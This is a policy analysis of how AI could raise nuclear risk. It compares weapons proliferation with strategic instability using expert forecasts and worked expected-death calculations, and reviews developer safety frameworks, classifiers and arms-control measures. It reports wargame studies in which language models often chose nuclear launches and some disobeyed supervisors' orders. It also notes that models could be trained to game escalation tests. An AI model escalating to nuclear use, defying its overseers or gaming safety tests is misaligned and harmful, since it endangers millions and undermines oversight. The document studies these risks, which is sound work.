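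Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model launches. In one of Touchent's scenarios, Alpha was already winning and did not need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs. The rate rose to 93 per cent when the prompt also told it to write out its analysis in English, but was 37 per cent when the same English prompt asked for the analysis in Japanese. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap between 93 per cent and the other two rates. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in all four languages tested, so a change of wording that restrains one model may have no effect on another.

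### From a game to a real adviser

None of these rates is a good estimate of how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis, because the models' choices could not kill anyone and the rules of the two games rewarded escalation. There is also no human baseline for the nuclear choices. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders had to fear real deaths. A fairer comparison would be with officials playing the same game, since people may also take risks in a game that they would never take in office.

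The inconsistency of the answers is stronger evidence, because it does not depend on how closely the game resembles a war. A model that recommends a nuclear threat the first time it is asked a question and no escalation the second time is unreliable, whichever answer is better. In a real crisis, staff would write the prompt in a hurry. Their choice of words, or a mention of a deadline, could change the advice without anyone noticing, and automation bias would make a leader less likely to question it.

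The games also give little support to Peters's proposal to use AI to predict an enemy's reactions. Payne found that the models' forecasts of their opponents' moves were within 50 points of the actual score 51 to 66 per cent of the time. But by that measure, a forecast of comprehensive economic sanctions (30 points) would count as accurate even if the opponent launched a full-scale conventional assault (80 points). In two games, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked. The opponents were also language models, which may be easier or harder to predict than people.

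A military system would have its own instructions, documents and software tools, so it might behave better or worse than the public models in these tests. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately. The simulations show that a model could give dangerous advice, but not how often that advice would reach a leader or change a decision.

The models in these studies are also no longer the newest. Touchent tested Claude Opus 4.6, which is more recent than the Claude models in the other two studies. In English, it never launched when Alpha was level or ahead, but it launched in 90 per cent of runs when that was the only way to win. Researchers would have to give successive models the same test to learn whether newer versions of Claude are more or less cautious, because each of these studies used a different version in a different test.

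## Comparing the two dangers on one scale

Expected deaths put a single bomb in new hands and a war between large arsenals on the same scale. On each route, the harm that AI adds is

added harm = (chance with AI − chance without AI) × deaths if it happens.

This measure gives a lot of weight to unlikely disasters with enormous death tolls. The formula also assumes that AI changes the chance of an event but not the number of people it kills.

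### Forecasts of nuclear war

Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, so nobody can calculate the chance of another from past cases, and the published figures are judgements. In the largest survey of specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts answered 1 per cent or less, and another quarter answered 18.5 per cent or more.

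The table lists these answers alongside older ones that Williams and colleagues collected. The last column gives each forecast as a chance per decade, assuming the danger is the same every year.

| Year | Who answered | Event | Median forecast | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 7% |
| 2005 | 79 security specialists | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 20% |
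| 2022 | 12 nuclear specialists | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 3.4% | 1.2% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Same | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million deaths before 2045 | 5% | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | Same | 1% | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 401 members of the public | Same | 10% | 5% |

The superforecasters' answers show how rough these numbers are. The 2022 group gave a slightly higher chance per decade to the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, than the 2024 group gave to the death of 10 million. The far larger death toll should be less likely. The groups were different, and the earlier one answered within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which may explain some of the gap, but the two medians can't both be precise.

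Discussion does little to close such gaps. The 2022 forecasts come from a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about several kinds of catastrophe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much.

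Forecasts about particular crises vary even more. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. In three workshops that Carnegie held in 2024, 36 experts forecast how imagined crises with North Korea, Russia and China would escalate, and their forecasts were again extraordinarily uncertain. The experts disagreed about how escalation happens, including whether an enemy would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after a conflict had killed many people.

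### Casualty estimates

The death tolls are also uncertain, though the smaller one has some historical basis. Williams and colleagues cite figures of 70,000 to 140,000 deaths from the Hiroshima bomb and 40,000 to 70,000 from the Nagasaki bomb. A new possessor might kill a million people if it attacked a larger city or used several weapons, but it might also use a weapon without killing anyone. Participants in the Carnegie workshops generally thought that a country at war with the United States would most probably cross the nuclear threshold with a test or a demonstration, not an attack on a city.

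There is no precedent for a nuclear war between great powers. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes both its likelihood and its consequences as highly uncertain. If the attackers hit many cities, smoke from the fires might cool the climate, an effect called nuclear winter, and greatly increase the number of deaths. A toll of 1 billion is a round number chosen for illustration, not the result of a model, though it is close to the tenth of humanity in the 2022 tournament.

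### A worked example

Suppose a great-power nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance of happening per decade and would kill 1 billion people. Suppose also that each new possessor of nuclear weapons has a 2 per cent chance of using one, and that this would kill 1 million people. All four numbers are illustrative, although the first is within the range of 0.6 to 1.2 per cent per decade implied by the 2022 forecasts.

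The great-power war then accounts for 10 million expected deaths per decade (0.01 × 1 billion), and each new possessor of nuclear weapons for 20,000 (0.02 × 1 million).

In Allison and Herzog's most alarming comparison, faster AI leads to 1.27 extra undetected weapons programmes per decade. If every one of them produced a weapon, they would add about 25,000 expected deaths (1.27 × 20,000). AI would add as many through strategic instability if it raised the chance of great-power war by 0.25 per cent of its present value (25,000 / 10 million), from 1 per cent to 1.0025 per cent.

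This calculation overstates the danger from the proliferation route. Many secret programmes would fail, and a weapon finished late in the decade would do most of its harm after the decade ended. If only a quarter of the programmes succeeded, a rise of 0.06 per cent would match them. The example also leaves out nuclear wars between India and Pakistan or on the Korean peninsula, which belong to the stability route because they involve states that already have nuclear weapons. The experts in Williams and colleagues' study thought these regional conflicts contributed about as much to the risk of catastrophe as the rivalries between great powers.

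So far the specialists' view looks very safe. But the example assumes that a war begun by a new possessor would stay small.

### If a small nuclear war draws in the great powers

Let s be the share of uses by new possessors that lead to a great-power nuclear war. Each use then kills d people directly and has a chance s of killing D more. With n extra possessors, a chance u that each uses a weapon, and a chance P of great-power war from other causes, the matching rise is

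r = n × u × (d + s × D) / (P × D),

which can be split into two parts:

r = (n × u × d) / (P × D) + (n × u × s) / P.

The first part is still 0.25 per cent. With s at 5 per cent, the second is 1.27 × 0.02 × 0.05 / 0.01, or 12.7 per cent. Together they come to about 13 per cent, so AI would now have to raise the chance of great-power war from 1 to 1.13 per cent to add as much harm as the new possessors do.

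The second part does not contain D, because once a small nuclear war can grow into a large one, the large war appears on both sides of the comparison and its death toll cancels out. If the large war killed 100 million people instead of 1 billion, the matching rise would be 15 per cent instead of 13. Better casualty estimates would therefore do little to settle the ranking.

The table shows how strongly the result depends on s. The second column uses Allison and Herzog's smaller figure of 0.23 extra programmes, which is based on the assumption that easier concealment does not tempt more governments to try.

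| Share of uses that draw in the great powers | Matching rise, 0.23 extra possessors | Matching rise, 1.27 extra possessors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 5% | 2.3% | 13% |
| 20% | 9% | 51% |
| 50% | 23% | 127% |

There is no good evidence for any row. The share would probably be higher if the new possessor were an ally or an enemy of a great power. Kempkey and colleagues write that India and Pakistan now have great-power patrons on opposing sides for the first time, and a future possessor might be in a similar position. But participants in Carnegie's workshops generally thought Washington was unlikely to answer a nuclear test or demonstration with a nuclear explosion of its own. If first use is usually a test or demonstration, most uses would kill few people and not escalate.

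The 2024 survey offers an indirect check. The median expert would raise the forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 30 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 20 per cent, on learning that a state other than Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2030. These answers suggest a larger effect than the worked example, in which each new possessor raises the chance of great-power war by only 10 per cent (0.02 × 0.05 is a tenth of 0.01). With 1.27 new possessors, the survey's figures would give a rise of 25 to 38 per cent.

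Williams and colleagues warn against reading these answers as cause and effect. Someone who learns that another state has built a bomb may also conclude that treaties have broken down or that a war is coming. The catastrophe they define, 10 million deaths, could also happen without involving the great powers. But the answers show that specialists would take a tenth nuclear-armed state seriously, and that anyone who assumes a low value of s needs to justify it.

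### How much AI raises the risk of war

The other unknown is how much AI changes the chance of war between states that already have nuclear weapons. No one has measured this, and a change large enough to decide the comparison could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the whole 1 per cent came from a 10 per cent chance of a severe crisis in the decade and a 10 per cent chance that such a crisis ended in nuclear war. If AI raised the second figure to 11.3 per cent, the total risk would rise by 13 per cent, from 1 per cent to 1.13 per cent. No simulation or historical record could detect a difference that small.

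AI could also add to the risk earlier, by making a conventional war more likely. The median expert in the 2024 survey put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent, and would multiply the forecast of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3 if it did. If we take those answers at face value, AI would have to raise the chance of an invasion from 25 to about 32.5 per cent to increase the risk of catastrophe by 13 per cent. That would be a large effect for one technology on one political decision, though an AI race would affect other rivalries as well.

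Williams and colleagues also asked about a policy they called "AI risk assessment". The median expert thought it would reduce the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. If the policy worked only by reducing dangers that AI creates, AI must already account for at least that share of the forecast risk. For the experts, the risk would then be 25 per cent higher with AI than without it (1 / 0.8 = 1.25), and for the superforecasters about 8 per cent higher. The 13 per cent in the example falls between these two figures. Both are rough guides, because a world in which governments adopted such a policy would probably be less dangerous in other ways too.

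The same survey gives little support to one of the most common arguments for the instability view. The median respondent would not change their forecast if experts agreed that better detection had made missile submarines significantly less reliable for a second strike. Many individuals would change theirs, but they disagreed on the direction. This contrasts with Shanahan's warning about such a breakthrough. The question covered only the years to 2030, and respondents may have expected governments to have other ways to retaliate in that period.

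### Objections to the instability view

AI might reduce the danger of war, as two former US officials argue in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast interview. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control with Russia, expects AI to be "hugely beneficial" to early warning. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, thinks it could give a president a few more minutes to decide. He adds that better conventional weapons might destroy targets now reserved for nuclear weapons, which could allow the United States to keep a smaller nuclear arsenal. Such conventional weapons also have a drawback, since his example of a target is a mobile missile launcher, which the enemy may be counting on for retaliation.

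We cannot rule out that AI would lower the risk of great-power war overall, in which case the proliferation route would be the larger danger, however small it was. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, analysts often do not know whether a proposed measure, such as reducing arsenals, would make nuclear war more or less likely. Even when the direction is uncertain, the expected effect need not be zero. If AI were equally likely to raise the risk by 30 per cent or lower it by 10 per cent, the average would be a rise of 10 per cent. That is less than the 13 per cent in the example but far more than the 0.25 per cent if small nuclear wars stay small.

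A second objection is that most of the danger predates AI. The 10 million expected deaths in the example therefore should not all be attributed to AI, but if AI raised that number by even 1 per cent, it would add 100,000 deaths, four times as many as 1.27 new possessors would add if their wars stayed small.

States can also decline to use AI where it is dangerous. McGuire argues that taking the president out of the launch decision would add much risk for very little benefit, and that the United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders. Some countries may therefore keep AI out of that decision out of self-interest. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that every nuclear power will hold back, especially if a race shortens the time for decisions. A government also cannot choose whether its rival uses AI, and the rival's use may push it towards launch on warning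 even if it uses none itself.

The proliferation route depends on political choices too, since a government that could hide a weapons programme may not want one.

Much more capable AI could reverse the ranking. Allison and Herzog write that in the worst case, advanced models might rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. The main bottleneck is producing fissile material rather than design, but a model that could also run a well-hidden enrichment plant would ease it. Bajema and Zarka suggest that AI can help directly only where people have turned a task into data or where machines already do the manual work. Progress in robotics and automated manufacturing is therefore a better sign of how close this is than a model's knowledge of physics.

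This possibility would affect stability as well as proliferation. AI good enough to run a hidden enrichment plant would probably also be good enough to search for submarines, plan military campaigns and alarm a rival about losing the AI race. If the example had 5 extra possessors instead of 1.27, and s stayed at 5 per cent, the matching increase would rise from 13 to 51 per cent. Whether the stability route grew by as much would depend on which obstacles AI removed first.

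### How the two routes affect each other

Treating the routes as separate and adding their risks misses some of the danger. A new possessor would have a small, vulnerable arsenal, which would create pressure to fire early, and it would have little experience of keeping weapons safe. Williams and colleagues cite at least 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 2000s. Vaddi describes how the United States spent decades improving its warheads and procedures to prevent accidental explosions and unauthorised use. A new possessor would be near the start of that process.

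Such a government might be tempted to fill the gaps with AI. McGuire thinks Russia automated part of its system because it did not trust its own people to carry out a launch order, and leaders who had built a bomb in secret could have the same worry. If AI helps more states get a weapon and makes them more likely to use it, the effects multiply. Suppose the number of new nuclear states rises from 0.17 to 1.44 per decade and the chance that each uses a weapon rises from 2 to 3 per cent. On its own, the first change would add 0.025 expected uses per decade and the second would add 0.002. Together they would add 0.040, almost 50 per cent more than the sum of the separate increases.

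Better sensors can create a conflict between the two goals. The satellites and software that search for hidden nuclear plants could also search for mobile launchers. In Allison and Herzog's fastest case, with more states tempted, a large investment in detection reduces the number of undetected programmes from 1.44 to 0.90 per decade. With s at 5 per cent, each new possessor accounts for about 1 million expected deaths, so the investment would prevent about 550,000. But the investment would do more harm than good if it frightened Russia or China enough to raise the chance of great-power war by more than 5.5 per cent.

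The conflict is avoidable. A plant doesn't move, so inspectors can look for one with images taken days or weeks apart, while an attacker has to follow a mobile launcher almost continuously. An international agency that photographed suspected plants once a week would reveal much less to a potential attacker about where mobile missiles are. The two uses would be harder to separate if the same national intelligence agency did both jobs.

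Successfully detecting a nuclear program can also cause a war by prompting an attack on it. Allison and Herzog's model leaves this out, although their article opens with the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Such an attack could draw in the target's allies before any new weapon existed. It could also persuade other governments that they need a bomb, particularly if they expected AI to make conventional attacks on them more effective.

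This feedback makes it easy to count the same harm twice. Kempkey and colleagues found a similar difficulty in their analysis of smaller wars. Treating connected causes separately can understate the total when the causes reinforce each other, and overstate it when one change, such as the spread of capable AI, drives several of them.

### Who holds which view

Few specialists have compared the two routes directly. Most argue for or against a particular mechanism, so readers have to infer their overall ranking from what they emphasise.

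| Position | Who holds it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| AI could weaken confidence in a second strike | Geist and Lohn; Shanahan | Governments act on what they believe a rival's AI can do, even if it works poorly |
| The greatest danger lies in conventional war | Ford | Fast targeting could hit nuclear forces by accident |
| A race for advanced AI could cause a war | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum; Rendall and colleagues | A state that expects a rival to dominate it may attack first |
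| AI could make nuclear decisions safer | Messmer; Vaddi and McGuire in ChinaTalk | Better warning gives leaders more time and information |
| Secret weapons programmes may become easier to hide | Allison and Herzog | Commercial technology improves faster than inspection |
| AI will not open nuclear weapons to many new states or groups | Bajema and Zarka; Frontier Model Forum | Fissile material remains scarce and hard to make |
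| The size of the risk is largely unknown | Scouras; Carnegie Endowment | There are almost no past cases, and experts disagree about how wars escalate |

Many of these positions are compatible. McGuire wants AI in early warning but is "profoundly worried" that AI will expose submarines. He would not count on them staying hidden for even the next five to ten years. Vaddi agrees that exposing submarines could transform deterrence but does not think AI is close to doing it.

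Nobody in the table appears to have published an estimate for both routes. Williams and colleagues' respondents named conflict between rivals and the spread of nuclear weapons as the main drivers of nuclear risk, but they were judging the total danger, not what AI adds to it. The case for putting instability first therefore rests mostly on the size of the existing arsenals, which makes even a small increase in the chance of war very dangerous. How far that argument holds depends on whether a nuclear war started by a new possessor could be kept from spreading to the states that hold those arsenals.

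## What the comparison means for AI safety policy

AI developers test for nuclear risk mainly by checking whether a model could help someone acquire a weapon. If nuclear-armed states account for more of the danger that AI adds, these tests address the smaller part of the problem. They still make sense, because a company can change what its model tells a stranger much more easily than it can change how a government uses AI in a crisis.

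### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat nuclear risk

OpenAI once tracked nuclear risk alongside biological risk. In the 2023 trial version of its safety policy, it put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in one category and graded the danger from low to critical. In 2024, OpenAI had nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics question a version of its o1 model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

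OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives nuclear risk a lower status than biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Those three areas are now Tracked Categories, in which OpenAI measures models before release and sets thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Nuclear and radiological capabilities are a Research Category, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. The framework defines the nuclear danger as a model that helps someone develop or get access to a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". Allison and Herzog worry about a similar danger, but the framework has no test for it.

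A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked. The route to harm must be plausible, and the relevant capability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be "net new", meaning out of reach with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI does not say which criterion nuclear weapons fail, but its later explanation suggests that it is measurability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with Californian and European law, states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". It adds that a weapon-maker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment.

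This newer document still lists nuclear weapons under CBRN and divides that category into three tiers. Tier 2 is for models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats, and tier 3 is for models that enable highly dangerous new threats or automate the production of a biological one. A model could therefore become much more useful to a nuclear weapons programme without clearly reaching a higher tier. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but that caution has little effect on nuclear risk because there is no specifically nuclear threshold.

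*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a mostly critical commentary on LessWrong, accepts the lower priority for nuclear risk and ranks biological weapons as by far the biggest of the four threats. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework again, after its Astra model had come close to a critical level of cyber capability.

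Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, also began with thresholds that covered all four kinds of weapon. In the policy's public change log, Anthropic (2026) records adding a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. This suited nuclear risk, because states can do more with AI's help than small groups can. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and in May it revised a threshold for producing new chemical or biological weapons. Nuclear weapons do not appear in the log's entries for 2026. The log only summarises changes, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic has stopped considering them.

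### Filtering dangerous conversations

A developer can guard against nuclear misuse without having a nuclear threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) suggests removing sensitive information from models or using classifiers (programs that flag dangerous conversations). Anthropic built such a classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The partnership makes sense because government specialists know which questions are worrying and the company knows how people use its model.

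Most people who ask about nuclear topics are harmless, which makes the dangerous ones hard to screen for. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of every million nuclear-related conversations are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest would flag about 1,010 conversations, of which only 9 or 10 would be dangerous. A company could have staff review them all, but blocking them automatically would mostly affect students and engineers.

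A classifier also works best against people who rely on public chatbots, and they are the least likely to get a bomb. A government that could build an enrichment plant could also run its own model, or download a public one and use it without a filter.

Theft is another gap. The Forum says it is hard to identify nuclear security knowledge that is harmful by itself, because planning an attack on a nuclear site is much like planning one on other critical infrastructure. Someone could ask about cameras and guard shifts without mentioning anything nuclear. The Forum therefore suggests that testing the defences of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing the models.

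### Why uplift tests miss instability

Uplift is convenient to measure because it involves one user, one model and a task that someone can grade. A researcher could give 60 people a planning task and let half of them use a model. If 12 of the 30 with the model succeed and 6 of the 30 without it do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The developer can then add a safeguard and repeat the test. A test for nuclear weapons would follow the same logic but use a substitute task, because the researcher may not legally be able to describe the real work.

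Suppose a military uses the same model to search satellite images for mobile missile launchers. The model works well, nobody misuses it, and human officers make every decision. A rival hears about the system, fears losing its ability to retaliate, and adopts launch on warning. The danger has increased, but the model's test score would not reflect this because the increase comes from the rival's reaction.

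OpenAI's "net new" criterion, which covers harms that were not possible with the tools available in 2021, makes AI's contribution to the risk of nuclear war difficult to track. Governments could already start a nuclear war with those tools, and AI would only make one more likely. The criterion is sensible for finding new threats, but it can exclude technologies that worsen existing ones.

The Frontier Model Forum's work leaves out instability by design. It covers only how AI might help malicious people, and a footnote excludes AI used inside nuclear facilities, for example in command, control and communications. The Forum concentrated on guarding civilian sites partly because this did not require highly classified information. That made the research possible, but it also meant that secrecy partly determined which risks the companies studied.

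Developers test for one capability that matters to strategic stability, though they classify it as cybersecurity. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers models that can attack well-protected systems without human help, and its 2025 framework lists hacking military systems as a possible result. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model to meet this threshold. A model with this capability might help someone break into an early-warning network. The safeguards are meant to stop misuse, but they would not settle what a military with approved access should be allowed to do.

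### The case for the present approach

Developers can decide who uses their models, but they have no authority over nuclear forces. They can also use public information to test, at least partly, how much a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. A realistic test of AI in nuclear command would need access to secret procedures and trained crews, so a company that claimed to have measured its models' effect on strategic stability would probably be giving false reassurance.

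A company can sometimes prevent more deaths by working on the smaller danger. In the worked example, 1.27 extra weapons programmes added about 25,000 expected deaths per decade if the resulting wars stayed small, while a 1 per cent rise in the chance of great-power war added 100,000. Suppose a developer's safeguards could remove half of the first harm but only 5 per cent of the second. Its work on acquisition would then prevent about 12,500 expected deaths per decade, compared with 5,000 for its work on instability.

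But a developer is unlikely to remove half of the first harm, because the states running those extra programmes can use other models. If its safeguards removed 5 per cent of that harm, they would prevent only 1,250 deaths. The case for the present approach therefore depends on how much a public chatbot helps a state weapons programme, which nobody has published a measurement of.

Developers also have more influence over instability than this defence implies, because some of them sell AI to armed forces. These companies can negotiate what military customers may do with their models, just as they can refuse dangerous requests from strangers.

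### Measures that address instability

Most of the measures that would reduce instability need a government to act. The table lists the main ones, with the evidence for each.

| Measure | Who could act | What it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation tests | Developers and outside researchers | Bad advice in a crisis | Simulations show unreliable advice, but not its effect on leaders |
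| Limits in military contracts | Developers and defence ministries | AI in launch decisions and in the intelligence behind them | Very little; one public dispute shows how hard limits are to enforce |
| Testing of AI in NC3 | Nuclear-armed governments | False alarms and automation bias | Similar methods exist for nuclear power stations |
| Fail-safe reviews | Each nuclear-armed government separately | Accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use | Past close calls, but no measured benefit |
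| Crisis channels | Rival governments | Accidents and conventional strikes that look like nuclear attacks | Expert judgement and a few simulations |
| Arms control | Rival governments | Fear of a disarming strike | A good record for weapons that inspectors can count, none for AI software |

Developers could start with escalation tests, since these need no classified information. In simulated crises, a model's advice can change between runs of the same prompt. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models in simulated settings. Some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

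A useful test would give each new model the same scenarios in several wordings and count how often its advice switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options. It could also check whether the model suggests telling the other side about an accident. A developer might set a limit, such as inconsistent advice on 1 per cent of scenarios, and warn military customers if a model exceeded it.

Developers might train models to pass escalation tests. A model that always recommended restraint would get a perfect score for consistency, even if it could not analyze the crisis correctly. Escalation tests are therefore better for finding unreliable models than for showing that a model is safe.

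### What a developer can refuse

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) suggests that developers voluntarily set red lines against putting AI in charge of nuclear launches. It resulted from a meeting the federation held in February 2026 with more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and research institutes. The report's policy options are for discussion, and the participants did not necessarily endorse them.

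A developer that refused to automate launches would lose little business, because few governments seem to want automated launches. Its contracts would be more useful if they also covered the use of AI to assess nuclear threats, perhaps by including the disclosure rule that Shanahan proposes. But the developer would have trouble enforcing such terms, since it usually cannot see how a customer uses a model on a classified network.

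It may also lose the customer. Later in February, Anthropic faced a Pentagon deadline in a dispute over the safeguards on its AI. The Federation says the case shows what can happen when industry and government are not aligned. A headline on the page of Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* mentions a "Pentagon blacklist", although Anthropic was expanding a separate agreement with the US government's purchasing agency.

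The dispute offers little evidence about nuclear use in particular, but it does show that the government has a strong position when it can buy from someone else. If one developer refuses to supply AI for nuclear planning and a competitor accepts, the government still gets the AI and the risk remains the same. Developers would have more influence if they all set the same limits, or if Congress wrote the limits into law. The Federation's report suggests that Congress use defence legislation and reporting requirements to protect human judgement in nuclear decisions.

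### Testing AI inside nuclear systems

Participants in the Federation's roundtable distinguished eight uses of AI in nuclear forces, from weapons research and maintenance to decision support and the direction of forces. They thought research might be one of the less risky uses and decision support could be extremely risky. They also noted that using AI to combine early-warning data might make accidental errors more likely, whereas the Federation's workshop a year earlier had classed early warning as low-stakes.

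The report recommends testing each use separately, because models can be very good at one task and unexpectedly bad at a similar one. The tests should cover false alarms, deliberate deception and changes in performance over time. They should also include the people who use the system, because automation bias can lead them to trust its output too much.

Such tests could find serious faults but could not prove that a system is extremely reliable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a crew and its software fail less than once in 10,000 alarms, a government would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. At half an hour each, the trials would take 15,000 hours, and a major software update might mean starting again. Automated tests are faster but leave out the crew. Governments would therefore still need warning systems that do not depend on the AI.

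It is also hard to decide which systems count as nuclear. Fujimoto and Benz describe a Pentagon strategy, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that uses AI to combine information from across the armed forces. One of its five lines of effort is to bring in nuclear command, control and communications. A program that starts out sorting conventional intelligence could therefore end up informing nuclear decisions without anyone deciding to use it that way. To prevent this, the Federation proposes "firebreaks" that would require new tests and approval before a tool was used for a more sensitive job.

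*AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), an article by Isabelle Williams for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes fail-safe reviews as a wider check. These are independent, periodic studies of how nuclear and related systems could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Williams thinks AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, namely that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test new technology adequately.

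Williams wants the reviews to cover AI in intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, because people can remain formally in control and still depend on AI for what they know. Reviewers with this broader scope might have asked whether anyone could trace a claim like the one about the Chinese ship back to its source, while a review limited to launch systems would have missed it.

A government can carry out a fail-safe review without waiting for its rivals, and it benefits from avoiding an accidental launch whatever they do. This makes a review easier to start than a treaty. But a secret review does nothing to reassure a rival that fears a disarming strike, and Williams does not measure how much reviews reduce risk. Governments could announce completed reviews and compare methods without revealing the weaknesses they found.

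### Crisis channels and arms control

Even a well-tested system will sometimes fail, and an enemy may take the failure for an attack. A working crisis channel would let a government explain that a drone had malfunctioned or that a strike on a nuclear-related site was a mistake. The Federation's report mentions CATALINK, a proposal for more resilient crisis communications, as a possible model. One roundtable participant argued that slow human diplomacy can itself prevent escalation.

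A government planning a real attack would also have a reason to call it an accident, so rivals would need ways to check each other's explanations. They could agree in advance what evidence to share, such as a drone's flight path. No one knows how many wars a better communication channel would prevent, but it would cost very little compared with a new weapon.

Arms control could reduce the fear of a disarming strike, which better software inside one country cannot do. Past agreements worked because they limited things inspectors could measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No similar instrument exists for AI models. Researchers can examine some of a model's internal workings, but not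 well enough to prove to rival governments how it will behave.

Limits on computing power are also a poor equivalent of limits on fissile material. In an essay for the roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment points out that the IAEA can define a significant quantity of uranium or plutonium. No comparable amount of computing power makes AI dangerous, because the danger also depends on data and training methods. Private companies also own much of the hardware, whereas states have always controlled the nuclear material in weapons programmes.

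Su and colleagues propose starting with smaller steps. Nuclear-armed states could identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising, then agree on what human oversight requires for each nuclear function. Safety standards and testing could follow. Su and colleagues suggest two existing forums for such talks, the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits and the Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament initiative, which both include states without nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz similarly see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which rely on transparency and cooperation instead of binding limits.

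Talks about software could also lead to limits on hardware. China might not believe an American promise never to use AI to search for its mobile launchers, but it could count the radar satellites needed for such a search. Limits on satellites or missile interceptors would restrict a disarming strike even if AI kept improving, though Pimpale doubts that the leading country would accept them.
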